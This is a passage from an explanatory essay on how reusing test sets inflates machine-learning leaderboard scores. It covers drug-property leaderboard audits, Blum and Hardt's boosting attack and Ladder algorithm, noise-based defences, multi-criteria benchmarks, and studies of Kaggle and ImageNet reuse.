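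Teams also differ in how many random seeds they can try. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports 2,100 training runs of BERT on four GLUE tasks in which only the seeds changed. The best validation scores were substantially higher than in earlier papers that used the same model and set-up, and the best score was still rising after hundreds of runs. Some of that gain is real, because some seeds do produce better models, but either way, teams that can afford more runs have an advantage.

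A limit on submissions in an open competition stops the richest team from checking the leaderboard a thousand times, but some teams will still use their full allowance while others submit only twice. Some entrants also follow the textbook rule against tuning on the test set, and others ignore it. The disclosure that Fregonara and colleagues urge would help readers of papers compare results fairly, but an entrant competing for prize money has little reason to volunteer the information.

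### An audit of drug-discovery leaderboards

Leaderboards with public test answers are especially exposed to unequal tuning. The Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC), for example, ranks models that predict how a possible drug will behave in the body. It has 22 leaderboards for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET), and anyone can download the test molecules and their answers. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) used the published code to try to reproduce the results of the top three models on every leaderboard, ten different models in all.

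Only three of the ten passed. Four failed because the code was missing or would not run. Koleiev and colleagues did not ask the developers for help, so some of these models might have worked with a little assistance.

A fifth, MiniMol, had a data leak. Its developers had tried to remove the test molecules from its training data by comparing the molecules' text codes. But one molecule can have several codes, depending for example on whether the code records its left- or right-handed form, so some test molecules stayed in.

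The remaining two, GradientBoost and XGBoost, came from one developer. Before tuning, a wrong function call pooled all the data and split it again at random, which put some of the test molecules into the validation set. Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split and reran both models. GradientBoost fell from first place to third on its leaderboard, and XGBoost fell from second to eighth.

Koleiev and colleagues then tested the effect of deliberately tuning models to the test set. They built a model for each of the 22 properties, choosing its input features and hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data. They then built a second set of models, using the test data to make those choices. The first set reached the top three on two leaderboards, while the second did so on ten, including five first places. On the liver injury leaderboard, tuning to the test set moved the model from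 16th place to second and raised its score from 0.86 to 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Even the ranks of models that weren't deliberately tuned on the test set are slightly inflated. For each property, Koleiev and colleagues built three versions of the model (basic, with selected features, and fully tuned) and counted whichever ranked highest on the test data. Picking the best of three this way is itself test-set tuning, though they treated the deliberately tuned models in the same way.

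The gains were much larger than most of those Fregonara and colleagues measured. Likely reasons are that the search covered input features as well as hyperparameters, that it used Bayesian optimisation, and that some of the test sets are tiny. The results also give a first look at regression. The deliberately tuned models ranked higher than the honest ones on five of the nine regression leaderboards and ten of the 13 classification leaderboards. This gives no sign that regression is more vulnerable to test-set tuning, although 22 leaderboards are too few to settle the question.

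Test-set tuning does not explain every high ranking on these leaderboards. MapLight, a model that uses the same input features for every property, was in the top three on 17 of the 22, more often than the deliberately tuned model. Koleiev and colleagues take this as a sign that MapLight ranks high because it is a good model, and its results mostly held up when they ran it again. The team is not neutral, since it includes staff of Receptor.AI, a company with its own ADMET models, which the paper presents as an example of good practice. But they did the deliberate tuning on their own models, so that experiment does not depend on how fairly they treated their rivals.

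### Small test sets and close contests

Suppose system A has a true accuracy of 81% and its builder tuned it on validation data. System B has a true accuracy of 80%, but its builder tuned it on the test set, which inflated its score by 0.9 standard errors. This is about the average inflation that Fregonara and colleagues found on RTE and MRPC.

On a test of 500 cases, A's real advantage is five correct answers. Tuning inflates B's score by about 1.6 points, or eight answers, so on average B comes out ahead, with 81.6% against 81%. On a test of 50,000 cases, A's advantage is 500 answers and the inflation is only about 80, so A wins comfortably. If A's true accuracy were 85%, its advantage on the small test would be 25 answers, and it would stay ahead on average.

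Many of the ADMET leaderboards have small test sets and closely matched entries. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, cleaned the 22 datasets and found that the smallest had 475 compounds. TDC holds back 20% for testing, so that test set would have about 95 compounds, and each would account for more than one percentage point of accuracy.

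Fredsgaard and colleagues compared eleven methods on these datasets without tuning any of them on test data. For each method and dataset, they averaged 250 scores from many different divisions of the compounds and several random seeds. A smaller evaluation, with one held-out part of the data and one seed, would have ranked the same method first overall only 37% of the time. They recommend testing any claimed improvement on several different divisions of the compounds.

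## How leaderboard scores leak the test labels, and how organisers limit the leak

The calculations so far assumed that a builder fixes all the versions of a system before seeing any scores. Competition entrants usually use each leaderboard score to decide what to try next, which statisticians call adaptivity. An adaptive entrant can inflate a score much further than someone who picks the best from a fixed list, even without seeing any test labels.

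### Why the usual guarantee fails

Suppose an entrant writes *k* submissions before seeing any scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one score on *n* test cases differs from the true accuracy by more than ε. The chance that at least one of the *k* scores is that far off cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, a rule called the union bound. Together they give

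chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2*k*e^(−2ε²*n*)

With 700 submissions and 4,000 test cases, the right-hand side falls to 5% at ε ≈ 0.036, so the organiser can be 95% confident that every score is within 3.6 percentage points of the true accuracy. With 700,000 submissions the margin would be only 4.6 points, because it grows as √((log *k*)/*n*).

Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once an entrant adapts a submission to earlier scores, because the submission then depends on the test cases.

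One way to repair the argument is to list every submission the entrant might make after every possible sequence of scores. The list does not depend on the test cases, so the union bound applies to it, but it is enormous. Even if the entrant learned only whether each submission had beaten 50%, there would be 2^700 possible sequences of 700 results, and each could lead to a different final submission. Replacing *k* with 2^700 widens the margin from 3.6 points to about 25. The logarithm of 2^*k* is proportional to *k*, so the margin now grows as √(*k*/*n*).

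### The boosting attack

That margin is only an upper limit, but Blum and Hardt devised an attack whose error really does grow as √(*k*/*n*). Their boosting attack needs no model and no training data. If every hidden label is either 0 or 1, the entrant does the following:

1. Submit *k* lists of random guesses.
2. Look at the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
4. For each test case, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

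Suppose the public leaderboard uses 4,000 labels and the entrant submits 700 random lists. The accuracy of a random list has a standard error of √(0.25/4,000), or 0.79 percentage points. The entrant keeps the lists that score above 50%, which will be about 350 of them. The upper half of a bell curve averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard errors above the middle, so the kept lists average about 50.63% accuracy.

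Each of the 350 lists has a 50.63% chance of being right about any given test case, so on average 177.2 of them are right, with a standard deviation of √350/2 ≈ 9.4. The majority is right when more than 175 lists are right. That threshold is 2.2 votes, or 0.24 standard deviations, below the average, and a normal variable exceeds such a threshold about 59% of the time. The majority vote therefore scores about 59% on the public leaderboard.

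On any other labels, the final vote scores about 50%, because the leaderboard scores contained no information about them. The entrant does not need to know which test cases count towards the public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 were public. The final vote scored far too well on the public labels but close to chance on the other 8,000.

The table compares the attack with simply picking the best random list, again with 4,000 public labels. The true accuracy is 50% throughout.

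| Random lists submitted | Public score of the best list | Public score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 700 | 52.5% | 59.3% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, strengthened the attack by also using the lists that scored below half. Reversing every answer in these lists made them score above half. On 1,000 labels, the leaderboard score climbed from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

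An honest entrant can accidentally do something similar to submitting random guesses. Blending several systems is a normal way to improve predictions. But an entrant who submits many variants and blends the ones that scored best on the leaderboard is choosing them partly for their luck on the public cases, and the blend adds that luck together.

### A simulated attack on the Heritage Health Prize

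Hardt also estimated what the attack could have done in a real competition, the Heritage Health Prize. This two-year Kaggle contest had a $3 million prize pool and asked entrants to predict how many days patients would spend in hospital. The answers were numbers, so he adapted the method. He started from two candidate solutions, made random mixtures that took each patient's prediction from one or the other, and combined the mixtures that scored better than the average of the two.

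In Hardt's simulation, about 700 submissions reduced the error from 0.462 to 0.452, which would have moved the entrant from 146th place on the public leaderboard to 6th. Hardt did not have the real answers, so he modelled plausible ones from information Kaggle had released, and he warned readers not to treat the figures as definitive. The number of submissions was realistic, since one team in the actual contest made 671.

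The attack would not have won the prize, because Kaggle decides its winners on withheld data, but it can still do harm. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, warn that someone might inflate a public score to discourage rivals from making a final submission, or work out the public labels and use them as extra training data. In the DrivenData competition mentioned earlier, part of the false gain would have carried over into the final score, because the public cases were counted again there.

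### Submission caps and rounding

Kaggle protects its public leaderboard mainly by limiting how often a team can submit. The gain from the boosting attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so the organiser has to cut the cap to a quarter to halve the gain. Five submissions a day for two months add up to 300, enough to gain about 6 points on 4,000 labels. A cap of ten for the whole contest would reduce the gain to about 1 point, no more than the entrant could get by picking the best of ten random lists.

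Caps that tight would also hurt honest entrants. Chaibub Neto and colleagues object that limiting submissions makes it harder for teams to refine their models, and the contest exists to produce better models. Dishonest entrants can get around the cap by opening extra accounts, although the rules usually forbid it.

Rounding the scores is an even weaker defence. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works on a test set of *n* labels as long as each reported score is within 1/√*n* of the exact one, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. When they wrote, Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which would be precise enough to attack a test set of ten billion cases.

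Rounding to whole percentage points wouldn't stop the attack either. With 4,000 labels and 700 random lists, about 184 would show a score of 51% or more. Their unrounded scores average about 51.0%, and their majority vote scores about 60%, slightly better than without rounding, because rounding removes the lists that scored barely above half, which carry the least information.

Rounding to the nearest 5 points would stop this version, because a random list almost never reaches the 52.5% needed to show as 55%. But an honest team might then work for weeks without seeing its score change. An attacker could also start from a submission whose score is near a rounding boundary, where a small improvement changes the displayed score.

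Entrants can still work out the test labels when organisers hide the scores and show only exact ranks. Zheng describes an entrant with two accounts who submits a random list of answers from one, then changes a single answer and submits the new list from the other. The ranks show which list is better. The entrant copies the better list, changes one more answer and submits it from the lower-ranked account. That account overtakes the other if the new answer is right; otherwise the ranks stay the same and the entrant tries a different answer. The accounts keep overtaking each other until every answer is correct, which takes roughly as many submissions as there are test cases.

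### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed showing a team a new score only when it is clearly better than the team's previous best. Their algorithm, the Ladder, has a step size η, for example 1 percentage point. In terms of accuracy, it handles each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the public test cases without showing the result.
2. Compare this score with the one the team's leaderboard entry currently shows.
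3. If the new score is higher by more than η, show it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, leave the old score in place.

If a team's entry shows 80% and its next submission scores 80.6%, the entry still shows 80%. If the following submission scores 81.4%, the entry changes to 81%. When a submission leaves the entry unchanged, the team can't tell how far it fell short.

The Ladder leaks little because it rarely shows a new score. Each change raises the displayed score by at least η, so the score can change at most about 1/η times after the first one is shown, however many submissions the team makes. Anyone who knew the team's strategy could reconstruct everything the team saw from a short list of when the score changed and what it changed to. There are far fewer such lists than sequences of hundreds of separate scores, so the union bound has fewer possibilities to cover.

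Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, describe a leaderboard whose possible sequences of feedback are easy to count. It shows only whether a submission beat the best so far, not its score, and it stops after 50 submissions or seven improvements, counting the first submission as an improvement. There are roughly 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement, compared with more than 500 trillion possible sequences of 49 unrestricted yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 test cases, the 95% margin of error is 2.4 points for the first submission and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

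The boosting attack gains very little from such a leaderboard. Among 700 random lists, the expected number that beat every earlier list is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/700 ≈ 7.1. The attacker therefore has about seven useful lists to combine instead of 350, and fewer if each must beat the previous best by a clear margin.

### What the Ladder guarantees

Blum and Hardt measure success by the leaderboard error, the largest gap at any time between the score shown and the true accuracy of the team's best submission so far. They prove that, with a suitable step size, this error is with high probability at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). The bound holds for every strategy, and the number of submissions, *k*, appears only inside the logarithm.

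Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than *n*² adaptively chosen submissions. The Ladder avoids this obstacle because it gives up on scoring every submission accurately and only keeps track of the best one.

The cube root makes the guarantee weak for test sets of ordinary size. Zheng calculates that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a leaderboard accurate to 10 points needs about 1,000 cases, and one accurate to 1 point needs about a million. For 700 submissions on 4,000 cases, Blum and Hardt's inequality guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 22 points of the true score, at 95% confidence. That is hardly better than the 25-point limit for 700 yes-or-no answers. The Ladder's advantage is clear with far more submissions. With 70,000, its limit rises to only about 25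 points, while the yes-or-no limit exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

The Ladder did much better in tests than this worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt adapted the boosting attack to it by combining only the lists that had improved the displayed score. The final score was no further from the truth than one would expect for the best-scoring of *k* random lists.

### A test on real Kaggle submissions

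A fixed step size is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also wrote a version of the algorithm that calculates the step size from the submissions. It compares each new submission with the team's previous best, case by case, and accepts an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference. When the two submissions make mostly the same mistakes, that standard error is small, so the algorithm can accept a modest improvement.

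Blum and Hardt ran this version on 1,785 submissions from Photo Quality Prediction, a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, 3,600 public test cases and 8,400 private ones. The rankings hardly changed. Within the top ten, the entries in sixth and eighth place swapped on the private leaderboard, and only fifth, sixth and seventh place changed on the public one. They concluded that these differences were not statistically significant.

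This is good evidence that the Ladder would not have spoiled an ordinary competition, but it doesn't tell us whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because that contest had little overfitting to prevent. The entrants had also seen a score for every submission. The Ladder would have given them less feedback, so they might have built worse systems.

Bertran and colleagues tested that possibility using AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus as the entrants. The agents built models for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predictions from census data. In some runs they saw a numerical score for each attempt, and in others they learned only whether it was the best so far. On data the agents never saw, those with yes-or-no feedback did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks. With three runs of each kind per task, small differences mean little, but there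 was no sign that the agents did worse without scores. Human teams might still find scores useful, for example when deciding whether an idea that failed narrowly is worth another try.

### Ways around the Ladder

The Ladder keeps a separate record for each account, so its protection depends on each entrant having only one. Zheng extended the guarantee to an entrant with *M* accounts and found that the limit on the error grows with the cube root of *M*. An entrant who opened a new account for every submission would see every score, rounded, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps a record for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team. An extra account then gives no advantage, but a team low in the ranking would have to overtake another entry to learn that it had improved.

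The version that sets its own step size has a different weakness, which Zheng exploited by changing two answers at a time. If both changes correct wrong answers, the score improves by 2/*n*. The standard error of the difference is only about 1.4/*n*, because the two submissions differ on so few cases, so the algorithm accepts the improvement and shows the new score. The entrant has then learned two labels and can repeat this with the next pair. A fixed step size of 1 point would block this on any large test set, because two answers out of 4,000 change the score by only 0.05 points.

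Small test sets cause more serious trouble. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated a contest with 120 cases, split about equally between training, the public leaderboard and the final test. Entrants had to predict a number from 1,000 features, none of which had any real connection to it. An attacker submitted a model for each feature alone and kept the feature that last made the displayed score jump. The attacker then tried adding each of the other features to it, again kept the one that caused the last jump, and repeated the process.

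After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the attacker had a model with ten features and an error of about 0.4 on the public leaderboard. Its expected error on the final test was about 1, the same as from predicting the average every time. The attack also worked on brain-scan data from an Alzheimer's disease challenge after Chaibub Neto and colleagues had shuffled the answers.

A simpler attack, which tried each feature once and combined those that seemed best, had gained little against the Ladder. The repeated version succeeded because each round started from the best model found so far, which gave the attacker another reliable piece of information. This version also needed unlimited submissions, which is a good reason to combine the Ladder with a cap on submissions when data are scarce.

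### Adding noise

Organisers can also limit the leak by adding random noise to the answers. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and four colleagues proposed a general method for doing this, the reusable holdout. It relies on differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal records. An algorithm has this property if changing any single record barely alters the probabilities of its possible outputs. If the records are test cases, an entrant who sees only these outputs can learn very little about any one label, and so has little to overfit to. The protection weakens gradually as the outputs accumulate, but it holds even when each question depends on earlier answers.

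Their best-known algorithm is Thresholdout. It is meant for an analyst who has training data and wants to check results against a holdout, meaning test data that the analyst cannot see. For each model it does the following:

1. Compute the model's score on the training data and its score on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little noise, return the training score.
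3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with some noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 84% on the training data and 83% on the holdout, Thresholdout will probably return 84%. The analyst already knew that number, and learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If another model scores 95% on the training data and 83% on the holdout, Thresholdout might return 83.4%. The analyst now knows that the model has overfitted, and the budget falls by one.

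According to Hardt, the number of times an analyst can safely use the holdout grows roughly as the square of its size, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many. Given the earlier result about *n*² submissions, no efficient method could do much better while still answering every question.

Thresholdout is less convenient for competitions. The organiser needs each system's training score, which a file of test predictions does not contain. Large models also often score close to 100% on their training data, so the gap between training and test scores would exceed the threshold for almost every submission and use up the budget. An organiser could avoid this by replacing the training data with a second labelled dataset, but that would leave fewer cases for the test. Hardt himself recommends the Ladder for leaderboards because it is more accurate there.

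*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) combines the two ideas by adding noise to the Ladder's comparisons and to the scores it shows. With *n* test cases, the error of this Shaky Ladder shrinks roughly as 1/*n*^0.4, compared with 1/*n*^(1/3) for the original. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about 316 times as many test cases, instead of 1,000 times as many. Hardt also proved that no algorithm can beat the original's rate if the scores it shows are always close to the measured ones, so the noise is essential to the improvement. An attack he designed against the original Ladder biased it badly but did not work on the noisy version.

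Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed a more practical remedy for small test sets. When a submission earns a new score, their LadderBoot algorithm draws random samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and shows the average score over those samples. This makes it harder for an attacker to tell which small change helped. LadderBoot resisted attacks better than the Ladder in their experiments, but it has no stronger mathematical guarantee.

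### Leaderboards with several criteria

All these versions of the Ladder assume one ranking, but many language-model benchmarks publish a score for each of several tasks, and users can weight the tasks as they like. Allouah and Duchi (2026) showed in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can undo much of the protection.

In an example based on one of theirs, model A has an error rate of 10% on one task and 90% on another. Model B is submitted next, with 40% on both, followed by model C, with 90% and 10%. With equal weights, A and C average 50% and B averages 40%. A leaderboard that showed only improvements in the average would therefore release no score for C. But C is the best of the three for a user who cares only about the second task, so a leaderboard that serves this user has to report it. With more tasks, more submissions can be the best for some user, and the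 organiser releases more scores.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how many test cases an organiser needs in the worst case to keep the best score so far accurate under every possible weighting of the criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the requirement grows only with log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions, as it does for a single ranking. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √*k*, which takes a number of criteria proportional only to log *k*. For a million submissions, log *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000. These are growth rates with unknown constants, so they do not give test-set sizes.

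At √*k*, the organiser needs as much data as it would to answer every adaptive question. This is the same rate as Thresholdout's, where *n* cases support about *n*² uses. The Ladder's advantage from tracking only the best submission is therefore lost. Surprisingly, the requirement stays at √*k* even if the leaderboard shows no scores and only names a model that is approximately the best for the chosen weighting.

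Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two models with different strengths and built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one model or the other, in this case at random. After submitting them all, they built a final router that followed the majority vote of the routers that had scored well, much as in the boosting attack.

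They compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's average score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it showed a router's scores on all the tasks, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. They counted a final router as a false winner if it ranked first against the real models on the questions used for feedback but not on held-out questions. The table shows how often this happened in 250 trials per benchmark.

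| Benchmark | Criteria | Questions used for feedback | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Pareto feedback revealed far more scores than scalar feedback. On HELM Capabilities, it revealed the scores of about 1,000 random routers per trial, compared with about two for scalar feedback. On HELM Lite, it revealed almost 13,000, while scalar feedback almost never revealed any. The final routers never ranked first on the held-out questions. Their average places there were between about third and sixth, so the attack made fairly good systems look like the best ones.

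Scalar feedback also did badly on three of the benchmarks, even though it showed only new records. Unlike the Ladder, it had no minimum step, so any improvement counted as a record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with scalar feedback, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger minimum steps reduced false winners further but also hid genuine improvements. The theoretical remedy, a noisy algorithm called the Frontier Ladder, releases a submission's scores only if it clearly improves the best result under some weighting of the criteria, but it needs much more data as the number of criteria grows.

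The attack was deliberate and used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, far more than the average of about ten per team in the 2025 ARC Prize. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

Their result weakens a reassuring explanation for why leaderboards often remain reliable in ordinary use, which the next section examines. Blum and Hardt suggested that entrants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own. That is plausible for a single score, but a developer who checks a table of ten task scores for any that went up gets much more information.

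### Use on live leaderboards

Blum and Hardt wrote in 2015 that it would be interesting to try the Ladder in a real competition. There is little evidence that organisers have widely adopted it. They may see no pressing need for it where a private leaderboard decides the prizes, and entrants like to see a score for every submission.

FINAL-Bench, which publishes benchmarks on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, appears to be an exception. Its LEADBOARD benchmark tests predictions of drug properties on 18,382 held-out compounds across 21 leaderboards. A summary on the website Plushcap describes a "Ladder-style mechanism" that shows only improvements larger than the measurement uncertainty. The organisers estimate how noisy the laboratory measurements are by comparing results for the same compound in different publications.

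If that laboratory noise sets the step size, the step does not depend on the number of test cases, whereas Blum and Hardt's does because it has to cover the luck of which cases are in the test. The 21 leaderboards average about 875 compounds each, and on the smaller ones a step based on laboratory noise could be too small to stop entrants from fitting their systems to the particular compounds in the test.

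## Whether years of reuse have overfitted public test sets

According to the worst-case theory, the most popular test sets should have become useless long ago. An adaptive entrant who tries *k* models on a test set of *n* cases can inflate a score by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), so the test set could become useless once *k* is about as large as *n*. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the number of models trained worldwide on popular datasets has passed that point.

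Two studies from 2019 looked for adaptive overfitting, and both found little sign of it. One compared public and private scores on Kaggle, and the other collected new test images for two old benchmarks. The studies are not independent, since all four researchers on the second also worked on the first.

### Public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's split test sets provide a natural experiment because entrants can overfit to the public cases but can barely overfit to the private ones. If the split is random, public scores that are consistently higher than private scores suggest overfitting.

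*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy, and first plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. With heavy overfitting, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two scores rose together and stayed close.

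They then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, which were probably tuned the most. The table shows the results for the four contests with the most submissions.

| Contest | Submissions | Public test cases | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | Public and private scores match |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | Public scores about 1 point higher |
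| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | Private scores about 1 point higher |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | Public and private scores match |

The speech contest had nearly eight submissions for every public test case, so almost any amount of overfitting was possible under the worst-case theory. But its top entries did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones.

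Roelofs and colleagues tested whether such gaps could be due to chance by using a null model of no overfitting. In this model, a submission's total number of mistakes is fixed, and the test cases are split at random into public and private parts of the same sizes as the real ones. The p-value is the probability that a random split produces a gap at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

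The Allstate contest had almost 200,000 test cases in all, so for a submission with 55% accuracy, the gap would have a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. Chance would produce a 1-point gap in fewer than one in 10,000 random splits.

By this strict test, many contests had larger gaps than chance would explain. Of the four largest contests, only the voting contest had roughly evenly spread p-values. The p-values were always smallest for the top 10% of submissions, larger for all submissions together, and largest for each team's first submission, which is the order overfitting would produce.

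But the null model makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It assumes a separate random split for every submission, whereas all submissions to a contest share one. If the public part happens to be slightly easy, thousands of similar submissions will show the same gap between public and private scores. Picking the top 10% by public score also favours lucky submissions, even if nobody adapted to the public test set. There was probably some overfitting, but the gaps among top entries were typically under one point.

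Five of the accuracy contests had much larger average gaps. In the worst, TAU Robot Surface Detection, the organisers confirmed that the public and private cases did not come from a simple random split. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, which contain much less information than 4,000 independent cases. A third had a public test set of 90 cases, where a score of 80% has a standard error of more than 4 points. The other two had private sets of 209 and 100 cases, so their private scores are unreliable.

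Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. That is reasonable, but it excludes some of the small contests where the theory predicts the most overfitting. They advise using at least 10,000 test cases.

Results looked similar in the other 86 contests, which used different scoring rules, although Kaggle's records lacked the detail needed for error bars. The study did not cover regression.

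The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by the lack of overfitting, and cites the Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues as evidence that public rankings predict private ones. But that study compared scores and deliberately left out rank changes. When many teams have nearly equal scores, chance alone can reorder them.

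Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting test set reuse makes results more reliable. Their data cannot settle this, because Kaggle limits submissions and awards prizes based on private scores, which discourages entrants from tuning their models to the public score. Without those rules, entrants might have overfitted more.

### New test pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Standing benchmarks usually have no private half to check against, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 (the CIFAR-10.1 set) and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research on the old and new pictures.

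Every model did worse on the new test images than on the original test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' rankings hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
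| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes. The first is chance, but with 10,000 new pictures, chance should move a score by no more than about 1 point. The second is adaptive overfitting, which would mean the old score exaggerated a model's true accuracy on the population the old pictures came from. The third is distribution shift, a difference between the populations the two test sets came from. In that case, the old score could be accurate, and the model does worse because the new pictures are harder.

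Separating the last two causes requires comparing a series of models, not just looking at one model's scores. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so overfitting should have inflated their scores more, and their gains over earlier models should have shrunk on new pictures. The gains grew instead, with each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set matched by about 1.7 extra points on the new one. For ImageNet the figure was 1.1. Recht and colleagues therefore blamed distribution shift.

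They also showed how easily such a shift can arise. For each candidate ImageNet picture, they asked at least ten paid workers whether it showed a given object. They then built three test sets of correctly labelled pictures from the same source, which differed only in how often workers had to select a picture for it to be included. On the set that best matched the original's selection rates, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. On a set with a stricter cut-off it was 3.2 points lower, and on the set of most often selected pictures it was 2.1 points higher.

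This evidence does not rule out some overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not show up in a comparison between models. Harder pictures can also make gains between models look larger by themselves, because a model that makes fewer mistakes tends to lose less accuracy on them. This could mask a small amount of overfitting in the later models.

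Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained most of the ImageNet drop by a form of selection bias, this time in the workers' votes. Many of the candidate pictures were unclear, so one that got a high approval rate from ten workers had often got it by chance. A picture from the original ImageNet with the same rate was more likely to deserve it.

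When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh votes per picture, workers approved the old pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this difference reduced the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The remaining fall could come from other differences between the pictures, from adaptive overfitting or from both, and it is impossible to tell which from these data.

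Later work suggests that the rankings are more stable than the scores. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. According to the essay, this stability does not extend to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks.

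Fregonara and colleagues point out that none of this work isolated the effect of tuning every compared model on the test set. They designed the controlled experiments described earlier to do so.

### Why reuse has done so little harm

The size of test sets partly explains why reuse has not done more damage. On the 50,000 ImageNet images that usually serve as the test set, a model with 75.6% accuracy has a standard error of only 0.19 points. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would inflate the score by about 0.6 points. Serious damage would therefore require researchers to adapt their models to the scores, and there are several theories about why such adaptation has not caused more trouble.

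**Similar models make similar mistakes, which reduces selection bias.** *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. The figure would have been 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

A standard bound implies that researchers could score about 257,000 models on ImageNet, all fixed in advance, and be 95% confident that every score was within 1 percentage point of the true accuracy. Accounting for how similar the models are to one another raises that number about fourfold.

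The effect on selection bias is modest, however. If two models with 75.6% accuracy agree on 85% of pictures, their errors have a correlation of about 0.6, which reduces selection bias by about a third under the formula given earlier. The protection against adaptive choices is also less certain, because the proof holds only if every model a researcher might test is similar to one in a limited set of representatives.

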